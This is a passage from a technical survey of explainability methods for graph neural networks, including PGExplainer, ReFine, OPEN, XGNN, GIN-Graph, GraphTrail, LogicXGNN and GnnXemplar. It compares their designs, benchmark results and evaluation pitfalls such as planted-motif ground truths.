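It is thus feasible to find a pattern that occurs once in 1,000 instances, but finding one that occurs once in 100,000 takes about 300,000 explanations. In a population of a million, only ten instances would have the rarer pattern. Sampling without repeats reduces the number of explanations needed to about 259,000. That is still more than a quarter of the population, so sampling saves much less than it does for common patterns.

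These figures are only for seeing the pattern at least once, and a reader could easily dismiss a single odd explanation among 3,000. The researcher would need about 9,150 explanations to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 pattern at least five times.

*Measuring What Matters* recommends testing an explainer on 50 to 100 instances at first and on at least 200 before production use. That advice is about the average quality of explanations, which a small sample may be enough to measure. But a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of missing a pattern that appears in one of every 1,000 graphs.

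Researchers can improve their chances of finding a rare pattern by choosing some kinds of instances more often than others. Running the model once on every instance takes little compute, so they could predict the whole population and then explain more of the errors, the uncertain predictions or the molecules with unusual structures. This helps only if the rare pattern coincides with something they can see without an explanation. The three-motif graphs in BAMultiShapes, which the GNN always misclassified, would stand out among the errors if some of them had correct labels. Without labels, researchers couldn't tell a confident wrong prediction for such a graph from a correct one.

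Sampling also does not help when every instance needs its own explanation, for example when a bank has to give each rejected applicant a reason. A general account of the model would not meet that need either, even if it took less computing. But the bank can produce each explanation when it makes the decision, and a few seconds of computing per applicant may be acceptable.

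## Explainers trained once on many graphs

When every instance needs its own explanation, explaining only a sample is not enough, so each explanation has to be faster to produce. PGExplainer does this with a shared explainer, a small network trained once on many instances. Luo and colleagues also argue that this training gives PGExplainer a "global view" of the model. The evidence that PGExplainer saves time is much stronger than the evidence that it has a global view.

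### Edges as independent random variables

PGExplainer has the same aim as GNNExplainer but treats the explanation subgraph as random. Each edge of the input graph belongs to it with some probability $\theta_{ij}$, independently of the other edges, so the probability of any particular subgraph is a product over the edges $\mathcal{E}$:

$$P(G_S)=\prod_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{E}}P(e_{ij}).$$

Here $e_{ij}$ is 1 if the subgraph contains the edge and 0 otherwise. The search over $2^M$ subgraphs becomes a search for $M$ probabilities.

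Because PGExplainer samples each edge independently, it can't represent some useful distributions over subgraphs. Suppose a molecule has two nitro groups and either one is enough for the prediction. Ideally, each random subgraph would contain exactly one complete group. But if each of the four nitrogen–oxygen bonds is included independently with probability 0.5, only 44% of subgraphs contain even one complete group. PGExplainer can still give all four bonds a high probability, but it can't represent a choice between the two groups. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Luo and colleagues called the independence assumption strong and asked which kinds of graph it would suit best and worst, which the published paper does not discuss.

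Gradient descent needs a loss with a slope, and a yes-or-no draw for each edge does not provide one. PGExplainer therefore replaces the draw with a weight between 0 and 1:

$$\hat e_{ij}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log\varepsilon-\log(1-\varepsilon)+\omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\text{Uniform}(0,1).$$

The edge's score $\omega_{ij}$ determines its probability, $\theta_{ij}=e^{\omega_{ij}}/(1+e^{\omega_{ij}})$. All the randomness comes from $\varepsilon$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the weights are to 0 or 1. The table shows the weights for an edge with a score of 2, and therefore a probability of 0.88.

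| Random number $\varepsilon$ | Weight at $\tau=5$ | Weight at $\tau=2$ | Weight at $\tau=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the weight becomes 1 in 88% of draws and 0 in the rest, as in the original yes-or-no draw. Luo and colleagues lowered the temperature only from 5 to 2 during training, because very low temperatures can make the optimisation harder.

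GNNExplainer runs the model once on an averaged graph, whereas PGExplainer draws several random graphs and averages the loss over them. If $\varepsilon$ is always 0.5, the two logarithms cancel and the weight is $\sigma(\omega_{ij}/\tau)$, much like an entry in GNNExplainer's mask. Luo, Zhao and colleagues compared random and fixed $\varepsilon$ in *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, an extended version of the PGExplainer paper. Random draws consistently improved the explanations on MUTAG.

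### One small network for all the edges

So far, each edge could still have its own separately optimised score. PGExplainer instead computes the scores with a small neural network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with trainable weights $\Psi$. For graph classification, its input is the pair of final vectors that the GNN has computed for the nodes at either end of the edge:

$$\omega_{ij}=\mathrm{MLP}_\Psi([z_i;z_j]).$$

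In node classification, an edge can matter for one node's prediction and be irrelevant to another's. The input therefore also includes the vector of the node $v$ whose prediction needs explaining:

$$\omega_{ij}=\mathrm{MLP}_\Psi([z_i;z_j;z_v]).$$

Training adjusts $\Psi$ to minimise one loss, summed over all the training instances $\mathcal{I}$:

$$\min_\Psi\;-\sum_{n\in\mathcal{I}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{c=1}^{C}P_\Phi\big(Y=c\mid G^{(n)}\big)\,\log P_\Phi\big(Y=c\mid \hat G_S^{(n,k)}\big).$$

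For each instance $n$, the sum compares the model's probabilities for all $C$ classes on the full graph with those on each of $K$ random weighted subgraphs. PGExplainer adds size and entropy penalties like GNNExplainer's.

Luo and colleagues' GNN gives each node a vector of 20 numbers, so the explanation network for graph classification, with one hidden layer of 64 units, has 2,689 trainable parameters however large the graphs are. GNNExplainer would need about 133,000 mask entries, one for each bond, to explain all of MUTAG.

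The explainer can be applied to a new molecule without retraining because the MLP's 2,689 parameters are shared across all graphs. The GNN runs once to compute a vector for each atom, the MLP scores each bond from the vectors of its two atoms, and the highest-scoring bonds form the explanation subgraph.

Sharing the network also makes the explanations more consistent. Two edges whose end nodes have the same pair of vectors get the same score, even if they are in different molecules. The two oxygens in a nitro group have the same surroundings, so PGExplainer gives their bonds the same score, while GNNExplainer can keep one and drop the other. This may be why PGExplainer marked complete nitro groups in the published MUTAG example and GNNExplainer did not. One of the NeurIPS reviewers suggested a similar reason.

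The same design has a drawback in graph classification. An edge's score depends only on the vectors of its two end nodes, which in a three-layer GNN contain no information from more than three edges away. In BAMultiShapes, an edge in a house would therefore get nearly the same score whether or not there is a grid elsewhere in the graph, even though the grid determines whether the house counts towards class 1 under the rule "exactly two motifs".

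### Accuracy and speed in the original experiments

Luo and colleagues tested PGExplainer on MUTAG and five synthetic data sets. Four of these came from Ying and colleagues and involve node classification:

- BA-Shapes is the random network with 80 houses described earlier.
- BA-Community joins two such networks and has eight classes.
- Tree-Cycles attaches 80 six-node rings to a binary tree.
- Tree-Grid attaches three-by-three grids to a binary tree instead.

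The fifth, BA-2motifs, was a new graph classification dataset of 1,000 graphs with 25 nodes each. Each is a Barabási–Albert graph with an attached motif that determines its class. The motif is a house in half of the graphs and a five-node ring in the other half.

The researchers treated the motifs as the correct explanations and measured accuracy by AUC, the area under the ROC curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge has a higher weight than a randomly chosen edge outside the motifs. Random weights would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1. The table combines the AUC results with the running times from the extended version. The last column, calculated from those times, gives the number of instances at which PGExplainer becomes faster overall.

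| Data set | GNNExplainer AUC | PGExplainer AUC | GNNExplainer, ms per instance | PGExplainer, ms per instance | PGExplainer training, seconds | Instances to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.925 | 0.963 | 651 | 10.9 | 4.6 | 8 |
| BA-Community | 0.836 | 0.945 | 697 | 24.1 | 25.4 | 38 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.948 | 0.987 | 690 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 9 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.875 | 0.907 | 713 | 6.7 | 18.5 | 27 |
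| BA-2motifs | 0.742 | 0.926 | 935 | 80.1 | 9.9 | 12 |
| MUTAG | 0.727 | 0.873 | 410 | 9.7 | 42.6 | 107 |

PGExplainer had the highest AUC on all six data sets. Its largest published relative gains were 13.0% for node classification, on BA-Community, and 24.7% for graph classification, on BA-2motifs. The 24.7% gain is over GNNExplainer. The best alternative on BA-2motifs was a gradient-based method with an AUC of 0.773, and PGExplainer's gain over it was 19.8%.

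PGExplainer was between 12 and 108 times faster per instance than GNNExplainer. Luo and colleagues exclude training time from these figures on the grounds that a few training instances are enough. Explaining all 4,337 molecules in MUTAG would take GNNExplainer about 30 minutes and PGExplainer about 85 seconds, including training. This makes PGExplainer 21 times faster rather than the published 42, though the speedup would grow with more molecules.

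To test how many training instances PGExplainer needs, Luo and colleagues trained it on 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 30 instances and split the rest equally between validation and testing. Training on one instance amounts to explaining that instance alone and applying the result to others. With more training instances, the AUC on unseen instances rose and varied less between runs, though PGExplainer already did fairly well with only a few.

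This is good evidence that a shared explainer can transfer to new graphs, at least when the same motif recurs. However, each of the five data sets in the test has only one or two kinds of motif, and the test did not include MUTAG. The researchers also tuned the method's settings on the validation instances. If they tuned for AUC, they needed the correct motifs, which someone explaining an unfamiliar model would not know.

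### What the "global view" amounts to

Luo and colleagues argue that PGExplainer has a global view because a single set of weights has to work for every training instance and so must capture what the explanations have in common. They call the result "model-level explanations for each instance" and credit the global view for the higher AUC. They also contrast PGExplainer with XGNN, which generates a typical graph for a class. That graph may not occur in any real molecule, whereas PGExplainer always marks part of the actual input and so preserves local fidelity.

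PGExplainer still outputs one mask per instance, so its explanations keep the index $i$ from the first section. None of these masks shows how the model treats molecules in general.

The NeurIPS reviewers raised this objection before publication. One wrote that the explanations were "still fundamentally local because they apply to a single node/graph". The paper's opening figure presents the NO2 group as the explanation for mutagens, but the reviewer noted that someone would still have to extract that shared motif from the individual masks. Luo and colleagues had criticised GNNExplainer for needing the same kind of extra step. Another reviewer pointed out that GNNExplainer can also explain several instances together, through its class prototypes. The meta-reviewer asked Luo and colleagues to avoid calling their work "global explanations". They still promised a global understanding of GNNs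 in the published paper, and they used the phrase "global explanations" in the extended version.

The AUC results do not show whether sharing an explainer's weights across graphs helps people understand the model. AUC compares each mask with the motif in its own graph, and the published figure averages these comparisons, so it would be the same if a separate optimisation had produced each of those same masks. The reviewer who called the explanations local thought that sharing the weights probably does help, but noted that the paper does not test this. One could test it by showing people masks from the shared explainer and from separate optimisations, then asking them to predict the model's output on new graphs.

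Any general description of the model that PGExplainer contains must be in its shared weights. The same reviewer accepted that these weights could count as a global explanation if the network were simple enough to interpret. In the extended version, Luo and colleagues replaced the MLP with a linear model on four data sets and found that it worked about as well. For graph classification, a linear model would have only 41 numbers, but each would multiply one coordinate of a learned vector, and these coordinates usually have no chemical meaning. Even if the weights were readable, they would explain how edges get their scores, not how motifs combine to determine a class.

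PGExplainer's explanations of individual graphs have to be combined to support a general statement, as an application to brain scans shows. Luo and colleagues trained a GNN on the brain networks of 460 people to predict which of two groups each person belonged to, based on a score that links brain activity to behaviour. PGExplainer produced a 76-by-76 matrix of weights for each person, and the researchers averaged these matrices over each group to get a general pattern. The importance of the brain regions in this pattern had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the results of an earlier statistical analysis. GNNExplainer's masks could be averaged in the same way, although PGExplainer's may be more consistent. That consistency could also help methods such as GLGExplainer, which combines PGExplainer's masks into formulas.

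### Whether planted motifs are the right answer

PGExplainer's original results also depend on which GNN it explains. Luo and colleagues first used the GNN that Ying and colleagues had designed for their experiments. In the extended version, they repeated the comparison with a standard graph convolutional network (GCN), using code that Holdijk and colleagues had written for a reproducibility challenge.

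| Data set | Test accuracy of the GCN | GNNExplainer AUC | PGExplainer AUC | PGExplainer AUC with the original GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 1.00 | 0.742 | 0.999 | 0.963 |
| BA-Community | 0.71 | 0.708 | 0.825 | 0.945 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.94 | 0.540 | 0.762 | 0.987 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.93 | 0.714 | 0.683 | 0.907 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.95 | 0.498 | 0.566 | 0.926 |
| MUTAG | 0.80 | 0.587 | 0.843 | 0.873 |

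PGExplainer still beat GNNExplainer on five of the six data sets, but its AUC on BA-2motifs fell from 0.926 to 0.566, only slightly better than random. The GCN classified 95% of the test graphs correctly, so it must have learned something that distinguishes the two classes. Because AUC was measured against the planted motifs, the low score could mean either that PGExplainer failed to find what the GCN was using or that the GCN was using something other than the complete motifs.

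Faber and colleagues made this criticism of planted motifs in 2021. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), they identified five problems:

- A model may not use one of the motifs at all, because constants in the network, called bias terms, can produce that class without it.
- A motif may contain redundant evidence. If part of it is enough for the prediction, an explainer cannot be expected to find the whole.
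- A trivial method, such as marking a node's nearest neighbours, may score well without reflecting how the model works.
- If the model performs poorly, a low score may be the model's fault and not the explainer's.
- The model's architecture may force it to process parts of the graph outside the motif, so that no explainer can isolate the motif.

BA-2motifs could easily have the first problem. A GNN could classify every graph correctly by detecting only the rings and assigning all other graphs to the house class. A correct explainer might then have an AUC of 1 on the ring graphs and about 0.5 on the house graphs, for an average of 0.75. GNNExplainer's original score was 0.742. This may be a coincidence, and we can't check because Luo and colleagues do not report AUC separately for the two classes.

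Other researchers share these concerns. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, cautions that it is not always clear whether a model used the supposedly correct explanation. *Zorro* (2021) compares collecting the true explanation to "asking the trained model what it was thinking about", which is impossible. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports that in some existing data sets even a random node or edge can recover the planted explanation. It introduces a generator of synthetic graphs designed to avoid the problems Faber and colleagues raised. On these graphs, leading explainers failed when the correct explanation was a large subgraph. *GInX-Eval* (2023) scores the planted motifs as well as the explainers' output, which helps check whether the supposedly correct explanation matters to the model.

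Planted motifs still have some use. Tan and colleagues ranked explainers on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a mutagenicity data set, once by how well the explanations matched the known motifs and once by how necessary and sufficient the explanation subgraphs were for the model's predictions. The two rankings were strongly positively correlated. Luo and colleagues removed edges from BA-Shapes and Tree-Grid in order of importance, and the GNN's accuracy fell faster with PGExplainer's ranking than with GNNExplainer's. That test measures the effect on the model directly, but both data sets are synthetic.

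### ReFine and training by class

PGExplainer uses the same network for every class. In *Towards Multi-Grained Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2021), Wang, Wu and colleagues argued that PGExplainer therefore cannot separate the patterns typical of one class from those of another. Their method, ReFine, trains a separate explainer for each predicted class. Each explainer has its own GNN to compute the node vectors and an MLP to score the edges.

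During this pre-training, ReFine adds a contrastive loss to a loss like PGExplainer's. For two graphs with predicted classes $c_1$ and $c_2$, it is the average of

$$(-1)^{\mathbb{1}[c_1=c_2]}\;\mu\big(h_1^\top h_2\big),$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are vectors summarising the two explanations and $\mu$ is a smooth function that increases with their similarity. When the classes match, the sign is negative, so minimising the loss makes the explanations more alike. When they differ, it makes the explanations less alike.

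ReFine then fine-tunes the explainer on the instance being explained, for about 20 steps on average. It samples a fixed number of edges according to their scores and checks whether the resulting subgraph preserves the prediction. This takes into account the combined effect of the edges. For example, two nitrogen–oxygen bonds from the same nitro group are stronger evidence of mutagenicity than two from different groups.

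Wang and colleagues measured how often the model gave the same prediction for the explanation subgraph alone as for the full graph. They varied the subgraph's size from 10% to 100% of the graph's edges and reported the area under the resulting curve. Besides Mutagenicity, they used VG-5 (objects in photographs and the relations between them), MNIST (handwritten digits as graphs of image patches) and BA-3motif (random networks with a house, ring or grid).

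| Explainer | Mutagenicity | VG-5 | MNIST | BA-3motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.535 | 0.528 |
| PGExplainer | 0.631 | 0.790 | 0.504 | 0.586 |
| ReFine, pre-training only | 0.945 | 0.906 | 0.587 | 0.616 |
| ReFine | 0.955 | 0.914 | 0.636 | 0.630 |

PGExplainer beat GNNExplainer only on BA-3motif, the one data set with planted motifs. On Mutagenicity it did much worse than GNNExplainer, and also worse than a simple gradient method (0.769). Luo and colleagues had found that PGExplainer did better than GNNExplainer on the same molecules, but they used a different GNN and measured agreement with known chemical groups. The new measure also favours GNNExplainer somewhat, because GNNExplainer optimises each mask to preserve the prediction on the graph being explained.

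ReFine scored highest on all four data sets, and most of its advantage over PGExplainer came from pre-training. Fine-tuning accounted for only 3% of the difference on Mutagenicity but 37% on MNIST. With 40% of the edges kept, fine-tuning raised the share of MNIST digits whose prediction stayed the same from 41.4% to 71.4%.

Fine-tuning brings back some of the time that separate optimisation takes. It took 0.82 seconds per molecule on Mutagenicity, compared with 2.03 for GNNExplainer and 0.03 for PGExplainer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ReFine cannot readily turn what it has learned about a class into a graph that people can inspect. That information stays in the weights of the class's explainer.

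### Graphs unlike the training data

A shared explainer learns from a particular set of graphs and may do worse on others. In *Towards Comprehensive and Prerequisite-Free Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this on Cora, which comes from a citation network, and Motif, which consists of synthetic graphs. In both data sets, the test graphs differ from the training graphs. Such a difference can be a covariate shift, where the kinds of graph change, or a concept shift, where the relation between graphs and labels changes.

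The explainer OPEN first sorts the training graphs into clusters, called environments, by structure and node features. It then generates many subgraphs for each environment and runs the model on them. It raises the probability of nodes and edges whose subgraphs preserve the prediction and lowers it for the others. It also mixes in node features from other environments, so it trains on combinations that the original data lack. This is meant to make the explainer work on a wider range of graphs than the training set contains.

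The table shows how often the model's predicted class changed when it received only the explanation subgraph, so lower is better.

| Test graphs differ in | PGExplainer | OPEN | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, number of links (covariate) | 50.1% | 33.2% | 14.0% |
| Cora, words (covariate) | 58.8% | 26.7% | 12.3% |
| Cora, number of links (concept) | 53.8% | 28.4% | 10.8% |
| Cora, words (concept) | 55.4% | 28.2% | 9.4% |
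| Motif, base graph (covariate) | 19.5% | 19.3% | 17.1% |
| Motif, size (covariate) | 25.4% | 11.2% | 5.1% |
| Motif, base graph (concept) | 4.7% | 7.7% | 2.3% |
| Motif, size (concept) | 53.9% | 36.9% | 8.9% |

OPEN beat PGExplainer in seven of the eight cases, but GNNExplainer beat both in all eight. Zhang and colleagues include GNNExplainer as a reference for ideal performance because it optimises afresh for each instance, so it has no training set that the instance could differ from. The comparison is less fair on Motif, where GNNExplainer kept about half of the edges under covariate shift and PGExplainer kept about a sixth. A larger subgraph is more likely to preserve the prediction. On Cora, the two kept similar shares.

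The shift in the data may not explain the whole gap. PGExplainer also did worse than GNNExplainer on Mutagenicity in Wang and colleagues' experiments, which did not deliberately change the population between training and testing. Also running both explainers on unshifted Cora graphs would show how much the shift contributed.

PGExplainer was also not always faster. Under covariate shift, it took about 48 seconds to explain 100 Cora graphs, compared with about 25 for GNNExplainer. On Motif, it took one second, compared with 19 to 29. Cora's graphs average about 450 nodes, far more than a typical molecule has, but Zhang and colleagues do not say whether size caused the difference.

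Zhang and colleagues describe OPEN as capturing nearly all of a GNN's decision logic, but acknowledge that they cannot readily verify this. OPEN, too, returns one explanation subgraph per instance, so a user would still have to work out that logic from the subgraphs.

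## Explanations that describe the whole model

Global explainers describe a model's logic across a class or population, so users don't have to work it out from individual subgraphs. These descriptions take several forms, each a different kind of claim. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Form | Invented example | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Class prototype | A generated molecule with a carbon ring and a nitro group | The model is almost certain that this graph is mutagenic |
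| Logical rule | "A nitro group, or an amino group on a ring" | The model classifies a molecule as mutagenic exactly when this condition holds |
| Exemplar | One paper in a citation network, with a description of similar papers | The model gives papers that fit the description the same class |
| Feature profile | A ranked list of words for the class "neural networks" | These words contribute most to that class on average |
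| Shared edit | "Replace the nitro group with a hydrogen atom" | This edit changes the prediction for a stated share of mutagenic molecules |

### Generated prototypes

*XGNN* (2020) introduced the first global explanations of GNNs. A program builds each of its prototypes from scratch, searching for a graph that the model assigns to a chosen class with the highest possible probability. GNNExplainer instead derives its prototypes from explanations of real graphs.

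XGNN uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. The program extends a partial graph edge by edge until it reaches a preset limit. Shin and colleagues give the reward at step $t$ as

$$R_t=p_c(G_{t+1})+\lambda_1\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\text{Rollout}_i(G_{t+1})+\lambda_2 R_{t,r}.$$

The first term is the model's probability for class $c$ after the new edge is added. The second comes from continuing the graph $m$ times, so the reward also reflects what the edge makes possible later. The third rewards graphs that obey domain rules, such as a limit of four bonds per carbon atom. People have to write these rules, but Kakkad and colleagues note that GNNInterpreter, a later generator, does not need them.

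Without such rules, a generator can produce graphs that score highly with the model but are uninformative to a user. *GIN-Graph* (Yue, Qu and Gan, 2025) shows two such graphs for the non-mutagenic class of MUTAG. One has a bond between almost every pair of atoms, and the other is a single long chain of atoms. The model gives both a probability of nearly 100% for that class, and their vectors are very similar to those of real molecules. GNNInterpreter optimises both properties.

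GIN-Graph tries to avoid such graphs by training two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into a graph, and a discriminator learns to tell generated graphs from real ones. The generator minimises

$$L_G+\lambda\,L_c\big(f(\hat g),c\big),$$

where $\hat g$ is the generated graph and $f$ the model being explained. $L_G$ is low when the discriminator rates the graph as realistic, and $L_c$ is low when the model assigns it to class $c$. To train the generator by gradient descent, GIN-Graph replaces yes-or-no edges with a continuous stand-in like PGExplainer's.

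A filter then checks each graph's ratio of edges to nodes, $x$. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of this ratio among real graphs of the class, the filter rejects anything more than $3\sigma$ from $\mu$. Yue and colleagues also score each graph by

$$v=\sqrt[3]{s\,p\,d},\qquad d=e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where $s$ is the similarity to real graphs and $p$ the model's probability for the class. For non-mutagens, $\mu$ is 1.12 and $\sigma$ is 0.044. A chain of ten atoms has nine bonds, so its ratio is 0.9, five standard deviations too low. Even with perfect similarity and probability, it would score only about 0.02.

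Whether a rejected graph is really invalid depends on the population of graphs the model will receive. The model does classify the long chain as non-mutagenic with near certainty. This result does not matter if the model will only receive real molecules, but it may be the most useful one for someone who wants to know how the model could go wrong on unusual inputs.

Yue and colleagues compared GIN-Graph with GNNInterpreter on four data sets. On Motif, where one of four small patterns determines the class, GIN-Graph's ten best graphs for the "house" class averaged 0.970, and GNNInterpreter's averaged 0.119. GIN-Graph's scores were close to zero for two of the three classes in Cyclicity, although the researchers judged some of those graphs acceptable by eye. They also used observation and prior knowledge of the data to pick the best graphs to show, and a user with an unfamiliar model would lack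 that knowledge.

On MUTAG, neither generator showed that both nitro and amino groups are evidence of mutagenicity. The dataset may be the reason. Yue and colleagues report an average of 1.12 bonds per atom, which suggests that they used the smaller MUTAG dataset. Every molecule in it has a nitro group, so the group's presence cannot by itself separate the classes.

The Motif data also show that the graph with the highest class probability need not be the pattern the model relies on. The GNN was more than 99% accurate on the original graphs in every class and at most 0.17% accurate once the researchers removed the motifs, so its predictions depended on the motifs. Yet the motifs alone did not maximise the class probability, and their vectors lay far from those of whole graphs. GIN-Graph recovered the motifs only after the researchers trimmed other nodes from the training graphs. They warn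 that trimming is risky when the important patterns are less clear, and on MUTAG it could break up carbon rings.

Like GNNExplainer's class prototypes, a single generated graph cannot represent "either of two patterns". For a model that follows the rule "at least two motifs" on BAMultiShapes, a generator might return only one of the combinations that satisfy the rule. It might also return a graph with all three motifs, if that has the highest probability, and a reader could then conclude that all three are necessary. Either result meets the generator's objective, which is to find one graph with a high probability.

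*XInsight* (2023) makes a similar criticism of XGNN, and its own method produces a range of graphs that a user can cluster. Several prototypes can show alternatives, but the user still has to decide which features of each matter. *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2022) finds XGNN's patterns intuitive but less precise than local explanations.

Yue and colleagues do not report what share of real graphs their prototypes account for, so readers cannot tell which graphs the prototypes leave out. Building prototypes into the model does not guarantee better explanations. In *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested two networks that learn class prototypes during training. Masking a faithful prototype should substantially change the model's predictions. By this test, neither network's prototypes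 explained its classes.

### Logical rules

Logical rules like GLGExplainer's can express alternatives, and anyone can compare the rules with the model on every graph in a population. *GRAPHTRAIL* (Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues, 2024) obtains such rules without a local explainer.

GraphTrail starts from each node's computation tree, which represents how a GNN processes that node. The tree has the node at the top, its neighbours below it, their neighbours below them, and so on for as many levels as the network has layers. A path can return to a node it has already visited, so the two-level tree of an oxygen in a nitro group has the nitrogen on the first level and both oxygens and the carbon on the second. The GNN always gives nodes with identical trees identical final vectors.

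This makes the search for patterns much smaller. A single average molecule has billions of subgraphs, but all of Mutagenicity has only about 131,500 atoms and therefore at most that many distinct trees. GraphTrail selects the most important trees by their Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's result among its members. For tree $i$ in a set $C$ of $m$ trees, the value is

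$$\psi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq C\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\big(V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)\big).$$

$V(S)$ measures how well the GNN classifies the data when its pooled vector includes only nodes whose trees are in $S$. It is the sum, over all graphs, of the logarithm of the probability the GNN gives the correct class. The formula averages, over all orders in which the trees could be added, how much adding tree $i$ improves $V$.

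Suppose there are two trees, A and B, and $V$ is −0.69 with neither, −0.30 with A, −0.50 with B and −0.10 with both. Tree A adds 0.39 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.395. Tree B's is 0.195. With many trees, GraphTrail samples subsets instead of trying them all. It also computes each tree's vector only once, so evaluating a new subset requires no more message passing.

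GraphTrail's last step is symbolic regression, an evolutionary search for a short formula. The search combines the selected trees with "and", "or", "not" and "exclusive or", and minimises the number of disagreements with the GNN plus a penalty for length. To make the formula readable, GraphTrail replaces each tree with the most common piece of a real graph that produces it.

GraphTrail's formula has to match the GNN's predictions, but $V$, which is used to score the trees, depends on the correct labels. A tree that regularly causes the GNN to make errors makes $V$ worse, so it gets a low Shapley value. GraphTrail may therefore discard patterns that someone auditing the model would most want to find.

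In tests with three random seeds, GraphTrail's formulas agreed with the GNN on 72% to 87% of graphs. On Mutagenicity, the formula included four of the eight general toxicophores that together identify 75% of the mutagens, and partial versions of two more. In the same tests, GLGExplainer's formulas agreed with the GNN on only 48% of graphs in BAMultiShapes and 62% in Mutagenicity, far below its published results. Armgaan and colleagues report that test data had leaked into training in GLGExplainer's original Mutagenicity experiment. These findings weaken the case that local explanations can yield a faithful general rule.

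*LogicXGNN* raises a similar problem with GraphTrail's own scores. Those scores measure how well a formula over computation trees agrees with the GNN, but users see subgraphs. LogicXGNN therefore looks for the published subgraphs in each test graph and applies the formula to those it finds. A prediction counts as correct only if exactly one class's rule holds and that class matches the GNN's prediction. The resulting score, called data-grounded fidelity, gives each class equal weight.

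| Data set | GraphTrail, over trees | GraphTrail, data-grounded | LogicXGNN, data-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 87% | 79.8% | 82.7% |
| Mutagenicity | 72% | 65.9% | 81.4% |
| NCI1 (anticancer activity) | 72% | 60.0% | 73.8% |
| BBBP (entry into the brain) | not tested | 50.0% | 85.3% |
| IMDB (actors in a film) | not tested | 35.4% | 74.2% |

The first column comes from different GNNs, so only the last two columns are directly comparable. GraphTrail scores 50% on BBBP, the same as a rule that puts every molecule in one class. None of its subgraphs for BBBP was chemically valid, so none matched a real molecule. GraphTrail's developers attribute the invalid subgraphs to a programming error that attached atom types to the wrong positions. The error did not affect the trees or the agreement measured over them.

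LogicXGNN builds its rules from properties of nodes. Each property combines the shape of a node's surroundings with a pattern of high or low values in the node's final vector. One decision tree finds which values matter, and a second turns the properties into rules for the classes. Further trees describe the properties in terms of the original node features. On 203,088 Reddit threads, the method finished in a little over an hour, while GraphTrail and GLGExplainer both exceeded the 12-hour limit. Its data-grounded fidelity was 87.4% on the Reddit threads but 59.7% on networks of Twitch users.

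The graphs that a rule leaves out are not always spread evenly. On BBBP, LogicXGNN's rules correctly accounted for 98.2% of one class but only 47.9% of the other. On BAMultiShapes, the LogicXGNN paper presents "at least two motifs" as the correct rule and reports recovering it in full, although graphs with all three motifs belong to class 0. If the GNN learned this exception, the recovered rule misdescribes how it classifies those graphs.

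GraphTrail's formulas also cannot express how often a pattern occurs. Different subgraphs can have the same computation trees, so, as Armgaan and colleagues point out, one could replace another in a formula without changing the formula's fidelity. For example, in rings of three and six identical nodes, every node has two neighbours of the same kind, so all the computation trees are the same. A formula that shows a six-membered ring may therefore describe a model that cannot distinguish that ring from a three-membered one.

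### Exemplars and feature profiles for nodes

Rules about motifs work best for small graphs with a few types of node. Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025) explain in *GNNXEMPLAR* why such rules break down when the task is to classify nodes in a large network. First, motifs rarely repeat exactly. Many molecules contain the same nitro group, but two papers in a citation network almost never have the same words and the same arrangement of neighbours. If the features are continuous, it is unclear what counts as a repeat. Second, checking whether one graph contains another is NP-hard, and these graphs are much larger. Third, a node can have thousands of others within two steps, so a person could not make sense of a picture of the motif.

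GnnXemplar looks for repetition among the vectors the GNN computes. It selects exemplars, which are real nodes that resemble many others in their class. The idea comes from a psychological theory that people classify new things by comparing them with remembered examples.

For each node, the method finds the $k$ training nodes with the closest vectors and the same predicted class. A node's representative power is the share of its class that has it among these nearest neighbours:

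$$\Pi(v)=\frac{|\{u: v\in k\text{-NN}(u)\}|}{|\{u:\Phi(u)=\Phi(v)\}|}.$$

Here $\Phi(u)$ is the model's prediction for node $u$. If the model classifies 100 accounts as "fraud" and one account is a near neighbour of 30 of them, that account's power is 0.30. A greedy procedure like GCFExplainer's then picks exemplars that together represent as many nodes as possible.

Comparing every node with every other would take too long on a large network, but a sample is enough. To estimate a node's power to within $\theta$ with probability $1-\delta$, the method needs

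$$z\geq\frac{(2+\theta)\ln(2/\delta)}{\theta^2}$$

sampled nodes. For an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this is about 3,025, whatever the size of the network.

A large language model (LLM) then writes a short program that should return "true" for the nodes an exemplar represents and "false" for others. It receives summaries of sample nodes from both groups. After each attempt, it also receives the nodes the program misclassified, and it revises the program until the accuracy is high enough or the attempts run out. Finally, it translates the program into ordinary language. The explanation of a class joins the descriptions of all its exemplars with "or".

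On eight data sets, these explanations agreed with the GNN on 78% to 93% of test nodes. The researchers also adapted three explainers designed for graph classification. In 14 of the 24 combinations of explainer and data set, the adapted methods ran out of memory, found no formula or produced output that could not apply to the data. The highest fidelity in the other ten was 0.56. GNNInterpreter's prototypes, used as rules, scored between 0.47 and 0.50.

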